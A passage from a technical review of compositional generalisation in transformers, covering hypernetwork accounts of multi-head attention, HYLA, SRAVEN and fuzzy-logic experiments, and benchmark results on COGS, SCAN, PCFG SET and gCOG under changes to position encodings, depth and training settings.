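Here q is the token that attends, xₖ is the vector of token k, Vₕ is the value matrix of head h, and Oₕ is its slice of the output matrix. The weight aₕ that head h places on token k differs for every pair of q and k. Once the layer has computed these weights, only multiplication and addition remain, so the two sums can change places:

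output at q = Σₖ ( Σₕ aₕ Oₕ Vₕ ) xₖ.

The bracket is now a single matrix that acts on token k. It is a weighted sum of the heads' fixed matrices OₕVₕ. The coefficients (a₁, a₂, …, a_H), one per head, are the latent code for this pair of tokens, and the bracket contains the weights of the value network.

In an example layer with two heads, each token's vector has two entries. Head 1 copies a token's first entry into the first place of the output, so O₁V₁ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Head 2 copies the second entry into that same place, so O₂V₂ has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The query attends to token A, with vector (6, 2), and token B, with vector (1, 4). Head 1 gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25, while head 2 gives each a weight of 0.5.

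| Token | Vector | Latent code | First row of the combined matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | (0.75, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.5) | (5.5, 0) |
| B | (1, 4) | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5) | (2.25, 0) |

The results add up to (7.75, 0). The usual head-by-head calculation gives the same answer, with head 1 contributing 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75 and head 2 contributing 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

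A layer with one head has only one matrix. If that matrix had the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), it would add a token's two entries. With attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, token A would give 0.75 × 8 = 6 and token B would give 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The weights scale the results, but the layer performs the same addition on every token. With two heads, the layer weighted the two entries 3 to 2 for token A and 1 to 2 for token B, so it applied a different operation to each token.

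Linear attention, a variant that skips the softmax and uses the scores directly, allows an even wider choice of operations. Its scores can be negative, so the code (1, −1) makes the two-head layer subtract the second entry from the first.

All pairs of tokens in a layer share the same matrices OₕVₕ. Schug and colleagues expect this sharing to encourage a network to reuse operations instead of learning a separate one for each situation.

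The identity is exact and holds for every multi-head attention layer, even one with random weights, but it is only one of several ways to rewrite the formula. *HyperMLP* (Lu and Yang, 2026) describes a single head as a two-layer network with one hidden unit for each token in the context. The head's score for each token is the activity of the corresponding unit. Schug and colleagues instead treat the scores for one pair of tokens across all heads as an instruction. Both descriptions are correct for the same layer, so the algebra can't show which one best fits what a trained network does. Lu and Yang also built a new layer from their description, and it outperformed softmax attention with the same number of parameters, but a successful redesign is weak evidence for the description behind it.

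### HYLA, a layer with a stronger hypernetwork

If the hypernetwork account is right, strengthening the hypernetwork should improve composition. Schug and colleagues designed Hypernetwork Linear Attention (HYLA) to test this, and in their conference slides Schug and colleagues call it an "experimental intervention". The layer computes

output at q = Σₖ ( Σₕ aₕ Oₕ ) φ( Σₕ aₕ Vₕ xₖ ),

where φ is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. HYLA mixes the heads' value matrices according to the code, applies the ReLU, and then mixes the output slices according to the same code. The value network thus becomes a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer. HYLA uses the same matrices as ordinary attention, so it adds no parameters.

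In the two-head example, the code (1, −1) gives 6 − 2 = 4 for token A and 1 − 4 = −3 for token B, and the ReLU turns the −3 into 0. The value network can therefore give a nonzero output only when the first entry is larger than the second, whereas an ordinary value network applies the same linear formula in both cases.

HYLA also normalises the scores across heads, whereas softmax works across tokens. It divides each score for a pair of tokens by

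√( (a₁² + … + a_H²) / H ).

The scores (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13), so the operation selected depends on the code's proportions and not on its overall size.

HYLA also applies the code twice, once to the value matrices and once to the output slices. As a result, even without the ReLU, a two-head layer mixes four products (O₁V₁, O₁V₂, O₂V₁ and O₂V₂), whereas ordinary attention mixes only O₁V₁ and O₂V₂.

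### Fuzzy logic: new combinations of known terms

Fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "not" to numbers between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smallest number, "or" takes the largest, and "not x" is 1 − x. Schug and colleagues built functions by joining several terms with "or". Each term joins all the variables with "and" and negates some of them, as in

f = (x₁ and not x₂ and x₃ and not x₄) or (not x₁ and x₂ and not x₃ and x₄).

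For the inputs 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the first bracket is the smallest of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.6. The second is the smallest of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.1. The function's value is therefore 0.6. Four variables allow 16 different terms, which make 120 pairs.

The model is given examples of a function's inputs and outputs and has to predict the output for a new input, without ever seeing the function's formula. This is in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Schug and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and held out 30%, 50% or 70% of the combinations of terms, but every term in a held-out combination also occurred in some training function.

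Softmax attention, linear attention and HYLA all handled the held-out combinations when the input contained enough examples. Scores fell as the researchers held out more combinations, but HYLA's fell less. The models differed little on the training functions, so HYLA's advantage was mainly on new combinations.

Every model failed when the functions consisted of terms that never occurred in training. This test goes beyond compositional generalisation, because the terms are new, but the failure suggests what the networks had learned. A network that had learned "and", "or" and "not" as separate operations could have built any of the 16 terms. These networks seem to have learned whole terms as units, and could recombine only those.

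### SRAVEN: new combinations of rules

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The pictures in each row change according to the same hidden rules. Schug and colleagues' version, SRAVEN, replaces each picture with four numbers from 0 to 7, and one rule governs each number across the row. There are eight rules:

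- keep the number constant
- add 1 at each step, add 2, subtract 1 or subtract 2 (four rules)
- add the first two numbers to get the third
- subtract one of the first two numbers from the other to get the third
- use the same three numbers in every row, in varying order.

Sums wrap around at 8, so 6 + 2 gives 0. A row might look like this:

| Rule | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
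| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Add 2 at each step | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the first two | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 at each step | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives eight panels and must produce the ninth. An answer counts only if all four numbers are correct.

The puzzle generator also shuffles the numbers in each panel, applying the same shuffle to every panel in a column. Panel 2 above, for example, might appear as (4, 3, 1, 0). The model therefore has to work out which numbers belong together before it can identify any rule. Psychologists had described this search for correspondences as a major difficulty of the original test.

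Two numbers can follow the same rule, and the order of the rules doesn't matter, so there are 330 combinations of four rules. Schug and colleagues held out 25% of these combinations. They trained models with 4, 8 or 16 layers, and up to four times the standard width, on 10 million to 40 million puzzles.

With enough data and a large enough model, all three kinds of attention solved 80% of the puzzles with held-out combinations. If errors on the four numbers are independent, the models got about 95% of individual numbers right. They improved on held-out combinations even though the extra training puzzles used the same rule combinations as before.

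HYLA's advantage was largest with small models and little data. With four layers and 20 million puzzles, it solved 69.1% of the held-out puzzles, against 56.6% for softmax attention and 56.3% for linear attention. The ordinary transformers also reached 80% at a larger scale, so HYLA's changes reduce the data and model size this task requires but are not necessary for solving it.

Schug and colleagues also varied the number of heads between 1 and 16. Accuracy on held-out combinations dropped noticeably with a single head, which fits the prediction that one head can only rescale one operation. But a layer with one head also has only one attention pattern, and some SRAVEN rules need numbers from two different panels, so either limitation could explain the drop.

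Schug and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies complicate this account, because researchers could remove all but one head from some layers of trained transformers with little loss of performance. They suggest a link between this result and a known problem in training modular networks, which often come to rely on a single module.

### Which of HYLA's changes matter

The researchers removed HYLA's changes one at a time to find out where its advantage came from. The fuzzy-logic scores below are the percentages of variation in the outputs that the model predicts, with 70% of combinations held out. The SRAVEN scores are the percentages of puzzles that four-layer models solved after training on 20 million puzzles. Each margin is the standard error over three runs.

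| Model | Fuzzy logic | SRAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 63.3 ± 2.3 | 56.6 ± 1.1 |
| Linear attention | 59.9 ± 5.2 | 56.3 ± 1.1 |
| HYLA | 81.1 ± 7.8 | 69.1 ± 1.9 |
| HYLA without normalisation across heads | 81.3 ± 7.9 | 62.5 ± 5.7 |
| HYLA without the ReLU | 84.5 ± 5.3 | 56.5 ± 0.2 |
| HYLA without either | 79.4 ± 7.4 | 56.3 ± 1.4 |
| HYLA with softmax instead of its own normalisation | 71.0 ± 7.1 | 38.2 ± 3.0 |

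Schug and colleagues conclude that the improvement requires both the ReLU and the normalisation, and the SRAVEN results support this. The advantage disappears without the ReLU and falls by about half without the normalisation, although the three runs varied so much that the size of the latter effect is uncertain.

The fuzzy-logic results don't fit that conclusion. HYLA without the ReLU scored slightly higher than the full version, and HYLA without either change still scored about 20 points above linear attention. That last version differs from linear attention only in applying the code to the output slices as well as to the value matrices. Schug and colleagues had suggested that a more expressive value network represents the nonlinear terms of fuzzy logic more efficiently, but the ReLU evidently didn't produce the gain on that task. The result still fits the broader idea that giving the code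 more control helps composition.

A separate group, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), repeated part of the SRAVEN experiment in *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer*, building on the original code and again holding out 25% of the rule combinations. With four layers and 40 million puzzles, HYLA kept its advantage, solving 73.2% against 58.1% for softmax attention. Their own layer solved 76.3%. It sets small attention scores to zero and adds a learned mixture of the first two rows' attention patterns to the last row's pattern. Its value network is linear, so scores can improve without HYLA's nonlinear one. The row-mixing step also builds in the fact that all three rows follow the same rules, which the other models had to learn.

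Schug and colleagues also tested HYLA on ordinary text, training models with 50 million parameters on 130 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. HYLA predicted text better than linear attention and almost as well as softmax attention. They take this as a sign that the hypernetwork mechanism might matter in large models. However, they measured only next-token prediction and held out no combinations, so the improvement over linear attention may have nothing to do with composition.

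### Reading rules from the latent code

The identity implies that a latent code exists, but a trained network need not organise its codes by operation. To see whether it does, Schug and colleagues took the final token, where the answer appears, and recorded its attention score to itself for each head in each layer. They then plotted the codes on a two-dimensional map that places similar codes close together.

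On fuzzy logic, the codes for held-out functions formed clusters that corresponded to the terms, and the function's output value only partly explained these clusters. On SRAVEN, the clusters in the last layer closely matched the rule needed for the answer, while those in earlier layers tended to reflect the size of the input numbers. In HYLA, the average codes for addition and subtraction were very similar. Schug and colleagues suggest that the network may use one operation for both and flip the sign of a number.

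They also trained a simple classifier to identify the SRAVEN rule from the code, using puzzles with training combinations, and tested it on held-out combinations. It identified the rules well, especially from the later layers. A rule therefore has a similar code in familiar and unfamiliar combinations, as the proposed mechanism requires. There would be little reason to expect this if the network had stored each training combination as a separate case.

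However, this evidence is correlational. A network that solves the puzzle needs information about the rule, and the attention scores might reflect that information without controlling the operation. A more direct test would replace the code for addition with the code for subtraction inside a trained network and check whether the network starts to subtract. Schug and colleagues instead changed the architecture, by using HYLA and varying the number of heads, which affected more than the code.

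### Inferring a task without being able to perform it

A further experiment by much of the same group shows how far apart a readable code and successful composition can be. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, generated tasks from six modules. Each module θₘ is a full matrix of weights for the first layer of a small network. A task code z gives the proportions in which to mix them:

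W(z) = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z₆θ₆.

The small network multiplies an input x by W(z), applies a nonlinear function σ and combines the results into one number, y. Each task uses two of the six modules. The transformer receives pairs of x and y for one task, followed by a new x, and must predict its y. Training covered 12 of the 15 possible two-module combinations, and the test used the other three.

The ordinary transformer fitted the training tasks fairly well but failed on the new pairs. Yet a linear formula fitted only on training tasks could recover z, which specifies the modules in use and their proportions, from the transformer's internal vectors on the new tasks. The transformer encoded this information but could not use it to produce correct answers.

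Kobayashi and colleagues then separated reading the examples from computing the answer. In the modified model, the transformer reads the examples and outputs a short code. A learned hypernetwork turns this code into the weights of a small network, which computes the answer for the new x. The researchers trained all the parts together on the final answer and never gave the model the true codes or modules. This bottleneck model succeeded on the new pairs.

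Two further tests supported the idea that only the bottleneck model had captured the modules. In one of them, the tasks came from a small network with random weights, unrelated to the six modules. The bottleneck model failed completely on these tasks, while the ordinary transformer had some success. The ordinary transformer therefore seems to have learned a more general way of estimating y from the examples that makes less use of the modules.

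The other test changed which modules appeared together in training. It drew on a theorem in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023), which gives conditions under which a hypernetwork that fits its training tasks perfectly will handle every combination of modules. One condition is that the training combinations link all the modules. If modules 1, 2 and 3 appear only with each other, and so do modules 4, 5 and 6, a network could order its hidden units one way for the first group and another way for the second. It would solve every training task, but adding module 1 to module 4 would combine units that don't correspond.

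Kobayashi and colleagues trained both models on six pairs of modules that linked all six modules, and then on six pairs that left the modules in two separate groups. The bottleneck model did much worse on new combinations when the groups were separate, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary transformer did equally badly in both cases.

The failure occurred even though attention can in principle represent a solution. Kobayashi and colleagues describe a single transformer layer that performs the task once it has z. One token holds the input x and another holds z. The layer has one head per module. The value matrix of head m computes θₘx and its attention score is exactly zₘ, so the heads add up to W(z)x. The feed-forward network then applies σ to produce y. In this design, which training did not find, the attention scores across heads are the task code, as in Schug and colleagues' identity.

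The trained models differed from this design in ways that may matter. The design uses linear attention and six heads, whereas the trained transformers used softmax attention and at most four heads per layer. Several layers could share the work of six heads, so the smaller number doesn't prove that the trained models lacked the capacity. A run with six or more heads in each layer would have been a closer test of whether training can find the solution.

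The ordinary transformers that failed also had several heads, so the hypernetwork identity applied to them too and cannot by itself explain why some transformers generalise. The difference has to come from how the trained weights use the code.

Differences between the tasks may also help explain why transformers succeeded on SRAVEN and fuzzy logic but not here. In SRAVEN, each rule produces its own number in the answer. In fuzzy logic, each term produces a value, and the function takes the largest. Kobayashi and colleagues' modules mix inside the small network, before σ, so the output for two modules is generally not a simple combination of their separate outputs. A transformer that had learned only what each module does alone could not use that to work out the output for both together.

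### Whether separation alone is enough

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the bottleneck model's success to keeping task inference separate from task execution. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested a similar separation on a wider range of tasks and found no general benefit. In their modified model, a transformer compressed the examples into a short vector, and a separate network used that vector to answer the query.

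Three of the tasks tested new combinations of familiar parts: Raven-style puzzles, a game about potions that transform stones, and data on cells in which biologists had switched off certain genes. Ordinary transformers and bottleneck models both generalised fairly well, with similar scores. Both did much worse on regression tasks whose inputs were more widely spread than in training.

The researchers could usually recover the correct task variables from the bottleneck, so the problem was in the network that used them. Replacing that network with the correct formula for the task greatly improved performance on most tasks where they tried it.

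The two results are compatible if the form of the second stage matters more than separating the two stages. Mittal and colleagues used a general-purpose network for the second stage. Kobayashi and colleagues used a hypernetwork that mirrored how they generated the tasks, so the architecture already contained part of the solution. This resembles the structural alignment that Li's theorem requires.

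Mittal and colleagues also came closer to the missing causal test by looking for internal units that they could alter to make a model answer as if it had inferred a different task. They found such units in the bottleneck but not in the ordinary transformer. They did not target attention scores across heads, so it is still unknown whether altering a latent code made of those scores would have the same effect.

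*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) describes a more extreme case of separation. A hypernetwork reads three examples of a transformation applied to a row of coloured cells, such as mirroring it, and outputs all the weights of a tiny transformer. The tiny transformer then applies the transformation to new rows without access to the examples. Training covered 14 transformations. A simple classifier could identify the transformation from the generated weights 60.9% of the time, against about 7% for random guessing.

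Fehr and Torr then tested ten new compositions, such as mirroring a row and then filling in part of it. The generated networks got 75.5% of the cells right but only 1% of the complete rows. When the hypernetwork also received a label for the transformation, the classifier's accuracy rose to 100%, but the share of correct rows on new compositions fell to 0.05%. Even in a model designed as a hypernetwork, weights that clearly reflected the task did not ensure composition. An important difference from SRAVEN is that each transformation appeared only on its own in the training data, whereas every SRAVEN training puzzle combined four rules.

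## Experiments on position encodings, depth and other design choices

In 2021, two groups found that transformers had failed early tests of composition partly because of ordinary settings, such as how they represent word order and how long they train. Both groups tested transformers on SCAN, COGS and PCFG SET, a benchmark of string operations. Changing such settings more than doubled the best transformer score on COGS, without a new attention mechanism such as HYLA.

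### PCFG SET: chains of string operations

Hupkes and colleagues built PCFG SET from ten operations and an alphabet of 520 symbols. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols of a string, "repeat" writes the string twice, and "append" joins two strings. The command "append swap F G H , repeat I J" therefore gives H G F I J I J. They matched the length and depth of the commands to those of English sentences and never used the same starting string twice, which made memorisation less useful.

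The systematicity test holds out four pairs of adjacent operations, such as "swap repeat". Training commands can contain both operations of a pair, but only if they aren't next to each other in that order. In the productivity test, training commands have up to eight operations, while test commands have at least nine, with an average of 11.5.

A six-layer transformer scored 92% on ordinary test commands, 72% on the held-out pairs and 50% on the longer commands. The drop to 72% surprised the researchers, because ordinary test commands already combine operations and strings in new ways. They suggest that the network may learn some frequent pairs, such as "repeat copy", as single units, which works only for pairs that occur in training. Few of the errors on longer commands came from stopping too early, since only 8% of the wrong answers appeared inside the right answer, as a truncated answer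 would.

### When to stop training

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, attributed the low score of 35% on COGS largely to the rule that ended training. Kim and Linzen had checked the network every 500 steps on a validation set of new sentences of the same kinds as the training sentences, and stopped after five checks without improvement. Any reasonable transformer soon gets nearly all of these sentences right, after which the validation results can't distinguish a network that generalises from one that doesn't. Accuracy on the generalisation set was still rising at that point. In some cases, stopping by this rule gave less than half the accuracy of longer training.

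When Csordás and colleagues removed the stopping rule from the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Changing the random seed from 1 to 2 in the original set-up cut accuracy to 2.5%. Their own best model reached 81%, with stable results across seeds. They trained it for a fixed 50,000 steps, changed the scaling of the input vectors, held the learning rate constant and switched off label smoothing, a technique that discourages a network from being fully confident.

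A validation set with new combinations would not have been enough if the researchers had selected networks by loss, which measures how little probability a network gives to the right answer. On COGS, both loss and accuracy on the generalisation set rose during training. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 to the right answers to two questions and gets both wrong. Later it assigns them 0.9 and 0.01 and gets the first one right. Accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, but average loss rises from 1.26 to 2.36 because the network now gives the second right answer a much lower probability.

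Csordás and colleagues had to analyse the generalisation set to discover this, and they warn that developing models on a test set risks overfitting to it. They recommend that benchmarks include a separate validation set for generalisation, with easier examples than the final test.

### Relative positions, scaling and shared layers

Newman and colleagues had earlier found that transformers often fail on longer outputs because they learn to stop at the positions where training outputs stopped. Csordás and colleagues tested whether relative position encodings would fix this. They trained networks on versions of SCAN that capped training outputs at different lengths, then tested them on longer outputs. The percentages below are medians of five runs.

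| Longest training output | Absolute positions | Relative positions | Relative positions and shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 24 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 25 | 19 | 31 | 71 |
| 26 | 29 | 61 | 100 |
| 27 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 24 | 100 | 100 |

Relative position encodings almost completely solved the length problem once training included outputs of up to 27 actions. They helped much less at the original limit of 22, where about 80% of the test commands use combinations of rules absent from training. Networks with relative positions scored about 20% there, as would a network that failed on all of these commands and got the rest right. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is recombining rules.

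The scaling of the input vectors mattered for networks with absolute positions, which add a position vector to each token's vector. If one is much larger, it can obscure the other. In the standard method, the size of the token vectors depends partly on the number of words in the vocabulary. Csordás and colleagues made it depend only on the number of entries in each vector, and divided the position vectors by the square root of that number, which makes them about 23 times smaller when there are 512 entries. The new scaling scored 80% on COGS, compared with 78% for the standard method and 62% for no scaling. All three networks scored 100% on ordinary validation sentences.

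On PCFG SET, Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. They also tried sharing one set of weights among all layers, so that an operation learned in one layer is available in all the others.

| Transformer | Held-out pairs | Longer commands |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 25 passes | 72% | 50% |
| Longer training | 87% | 65% |
| Longer training, shared layers | 93% | 78% |
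| Longer training, shared layers, relative positions | 96% | 85% |

They credit longer training with the first improvement, but that network also used the new scaling. Networks trained equally long with the standard scaling averaged 47% on the longer commands, with a standard deviation of 27 points between runs. The extra training therefore helped reliably only in combination with another change.

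Accuracy hardly improved on some tests. CFQ, a benchmark of questions that a network must translate into database queries, has three splits that make the combinations in the test as different as possible from those in training. The best average accuracy on these splits was 20%, against 19% in earlier work. Shared layers slightly reduced accuracy on COGS.

### Five design choices on twelve tasks

In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) varied five design choices in small transformers and tested them on six standard benchmark splits and six simpler tasks, such as adding numbers or reversing a list of digits. Each row of the table below includes the changes in the rows above it, and the last column averages all 12 tasks.

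| Model | Addition | PCFG SET, longer commands | PCFG SET, held-out pairs | COGS | SCAN "jump" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions, 2 layers | 0.5% | 17.4% | 43.4% | 17.7% | 0.3% | 13.7% |
| Relative positions | 97.8% | 19.4% | 37.4% | 15.9% | 1.0% | 34.6% |
| Copying decoder | 97.7% | 33.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 40.3% |
| 4 layers, each twice as wide | 95.7% | 51.3% | 77.0% | 46.2% | 0.4% | 46.4% |
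| Shared layers | 99.1% | 58.9% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 0.2% | 52.7% |

Relative positions raised the average by 21 points, but about 20 of those came from three tasks: addition, addition with negative numbers, and reversal. In this version, the relative encoding also linked output positions to input positions, which suits tasks that handle digits one by one. On duplication, where the network must write a list twice, the link reduced accuracy from 44.4% to 1.7%.

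The copying decoder uses a learned weight to mix two sets of probabilities for the next output token. One comes from the usual output layer and the other from attention to the input, which gives each input token a probability of being copied. Copying plausibly helps on COGS, where outputs repeat many of the input's nouns, but it can't help much on SCAN, because the outputs use different words from the inputs.

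Adding layers had mixed effects. Among models with narrow layers, the average rose from 40.3% with two layers to 47.9% with four, then fell to 37.5% with six. Ontañón and colleagues report that the larger models might have done better with a lower learning rate, so the drop may not be due to depth. They also conclude that sharing weights across layers hurt performance on COGS, although in their results it hurt in four of the six model sizes and helped slightly in the other two.

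None of the changes helped with SCAN's "jump" split, where accuracy never exceeded 2%. Ontañón and colleagues attribute this to the lack of training examples that use "jump" in context. Lake and Baroni explained the failure of recurrent networks on the same split in the same way.

Even low-level software details affected the results. When Ontañón and colleagues rewrote their transformer in another programming library, they could not reproduce some of their scores until they copied the original's random starting values and placement of normalisation steps.

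### Changing the form of the answer

The largest gain on COGS came from having the network tag each input word instead of writing out a logical form. Each word received five tags: its parent, its role, its category, its determiner if it is a noun, and the verb's name if it is a verb. In "A rose was helped by a dog", for example, the parent of both "rose" and "dog" is "helped", but "rose" has the role of theme and "dog" the role of agent. A simple program then assembles the logical form from the tags.

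The best tagging model reached 78.4%, compared with 52.0% for the best model that generated logical forms. The tagging model had some success on all three structural cases, where Ontañón and colleagues' ordinary models scored at or near zero. The table compares the tagging model with a six-layer model that shared weights between layers, generated logical forms and scored 47.5% overall.

| COGS case | Six-layer model writing logical forms | Best tagging model |
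|---|---|---|
| Modifier on a subject, seen only on objects | 0% | 29.9% |
| Deeper nesting of modifiers | 0% | 68.1% |
| Deeper nesting of clauses such as "Emma said that …" | 0% | 23.3% |
| Verb seen alone, then used in an infinitive | 76.6% | 0.1% |

With tagging, the network outputs one tag per word, so it no longer has to predict where the output ends or generate a long formula. Ontañón and colleagues suggest that the part of a transformer that reads the input may analyse a new structure correctly, while the part that writes the output can't turn that analysis into the right answer. However, designing the tags requires knowing how the task is structured, so the designer supplies some of the compositional structure that the network would otherwise have to learn.

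The breakdown also affects how to interpret the 81% that Csordás and colleagues achieved without tags. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that COGS has 18 lexical cases and three structural ones. Each case has the same number of test sentences, so a network can score up to 85.7% with no structural generalisation. A later benchmark, SLOG, adds 17 structural cases to address this imbalance.

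### Later work on position encodings

Many large open models now use rotary encoding, as *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) notes. This relative method rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In a simplified version with 10 degrees per position, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40. The difference is 30 degrees, the same as for positions 107 and 104, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

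Experiments since 2021 have given conflicting results about which position encoding is best. A decoder-only transformer can do without one because each token attends only to earlier tokens, which gives the network some information about order. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which decoder-only models without position encoding beat models with absolute position encodings on SCAN, copying and reversing. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) describes rotary encoding as poor at handling longer inputs.

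But *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports an advantage for rotary encoding on a different test. The test measured whether networks trained on a main task and a related one transferred the ability to handle longer inputs from the related task to the main one. Rotary encoding consistently helped this transfer more than no encoding did. The two findings are compatible, because an encoding that works badly on a single task might still help a network apply what it learns from one task to another.

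*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares rotary and absolute encodings in networks trained on search procedures that explore branches in different orders. Rotary encoding did better in 71 of 81 matched comparisons, and its average lead grew from 0.6 points in small models to 1.2 in medium and 3.3 in large ones. In one comparison between large models trained on a mixture of search orders, accuracy was 54.3% with rotary encoding and 42.2% with absolute encoding. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on chains of functions, and a later section covers its results.

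### Depth at a fixed number of parameters

Adding layers normally makes a model larger, so a deeper model may do better simply because it has more parameters. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, separated the two effects by making the feed-forward network in each layer narrower as they added layers. If the token vectors have d entries and the feed-forward network has f hidden units, a layer has about

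2df + 4d²

parameters. With d = 512 and f = 2,048, four layers have about 12.6 million parameters. Eight layers have the same total if f falls to 512. The attention computation in each layer stays the same size.

Petty and colleagues compared transformers of different depths at three sizes, with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters. They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on each of four composition tasks, including COGS. Deeper models generally did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. On COGS, accuracy levelled off at four to six layers in all three size groups. On a version of COGS with simpler logical forms, it levelled off at two to four. Both versions test the same sentences, so the format of the output affects how much depth a model can use.

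The benefit on COGS was almost entirely lexical, and even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed on structural cases. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that the lexical gains are hard to interpret, because the web text can contain the test words in the positions that COGS holds out, such as "hedgehog" as an object.

Deeper models also predicted web text better, which could have explained their advantage. To check, the researchers compared fully trained shallower models with deeper models from earlier in training that predicted text equally well. The deeper models still generalised better on COGS, up to about six layers. They also did better than shallower models with the same loss on ordinary COGS sentences. These checks support a separate effect of depth, but each used a single run per condition.

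Language modelling got worse once the feed-forward network had fewer hidden units than the token vectors had entries, which in the example above would happen just beyond eight layers. The very deep models in this experiment therefore also had unusually narrow feed-forward networks, so their results don't show what depth would do without that narrowing.

### Compositional Attention

Mittal, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) changed the attention heads in *Compositional Attention*. In an ordinary head, the search (by the queries and keys) is always paired with the same retrieval (by the value matrix).

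In their example, a picture contains objects with a colour, a shape and a location. One question requires finding an object by colour and reporting its shape, and another requires finding an object by shape and reporting its location. An ordinary layer can learn one head for each question. A third question asks for the location of an object of a given colour. The layer can't combine the first head's search by colour with the second head's retrieval of location, so it needs a third head.

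Compositional Attention removes the fixed pairing. A layer has several searches and a shared pool of value matrices. Search i is applied to every value matrix j, giving

retrievalᵢⱼ = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √dₖ) Vⱼ.

A second attention step then gives each candidate a weight cᵢⱼ that depends on the context, and the output of search i is the weighted sum Σⱼ cᵢⱼ retrievalᵢⱼ. For the third question, the search by colour might retrieve both "square" and "top left", and the second step could give them weights of 0.05 and 0.95. A layer with four searches and four value matrices can form 16 pairings, while four ordinary heads can form only four.

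The researchers tested the idea on a task in which each object specifies which feature every search should retrieve. With two searches and three features, there are 3² = 9 possible sets of instructions. The networks trained on some of these sets and were tested on the rest, and Compositional Attention consistently made smaller errors than ordinary attention. This test matches the proposed mechanism most closely, because the new combinations are exactly the pairings that the layer makes available.

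Results on other benchmarks were less clear. On questions about relations between two objects in a picture, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.8% with three value matrices, but with four it was only 84.9%. On SCAN with training outputs of up to 27 actions, the best version of Compositional Attention scored 49%, against 22% for ordinary attention. Csordás and colleagues had reached 100% at that limit with relative positions, without changing how heads pair searches with retrievals. At the original limit of 22 actions, Compositional Attention scored no more than 2%.

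### gCOG: more distractors, new combinations and deeper instructions

*On the generalization capacity of neural networks during generic multimodal reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) compares several architectures on gCOG, a benchmark unrelated to COGS. A network receives a ten-by-ten grid of coloured letters and an instruction, such as to report whether there is a red "d" or where a blue "a" is. Instructions can also be conditional, so that the answer to one question determines which of two others the network should answer. The benchmark tests three kinds of generalisation separately.

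In the first test, networks trained with one to five irrelevant objects faced up to 40. The second used new combinations, such as asking for the location of a red "b" when training had paired that object only with other questions. In the third, networks trained on single questions and on instructions with one condition had to follow instructions with nested conditions.

Ito and colleagues gave some transformers cross-attention, in which queries from the instruction attend directly to the grid. Others used ordinary self-attention over a single sequence containing both the instruction and the grid, or processed the two separately before merging them.

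| Test | Networks with cross-attention | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Many more distractors | Excellent | Much worse beyond 10 distractors |
| New pairings of question and object | Over 97% | Over 78% |
| New combinations with one condition | Up to 65.7% | Up to 54.1% |
| Nested conditions | At or below chance | At or below chance |

Chance accuracy was about 33% on the pairings of question and object. A standard transformer without cross-attention also improved on the first two kinds of test when Ito and colleagues increased it from one layer to four. Adding attention heads helped less. Neither change improved results on nested conditions, and relative position encodings made no difference there either.

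Relative positions failed on gCOG, although they succeeded on SCAN. One likely reason is that SCAN networks write a sequence and have to decide when to stop, a problem that relative positions fixed, while gCOG networks only choose a single answer from a list. Ito and colleagues suggest that nested conditions require a network to build a new structure, while new pairings only require it to put different contents into a structure it already knows. Their largest transformer had four layers, however, so the experiment can't rule out that much deeper models would succeed.

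### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch on one artificial task, so a change that helped might make no difference in a general language model. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, using the same baseline, training data and settings for each. The modifications included changes to attention, feed-forward networks, normalisation and the connections between layers.

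Six modifications appeared to improve average accuracy on 12 general benchmarks, six reduced it, and seven fell within the range of random variation. With so many changes tested, some were likely to improve accuracy by chance, and only two improvements remained after a statistical correction for this. One, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, which sets any attention weight below the average to zero, improved accuracy at both model sizes.

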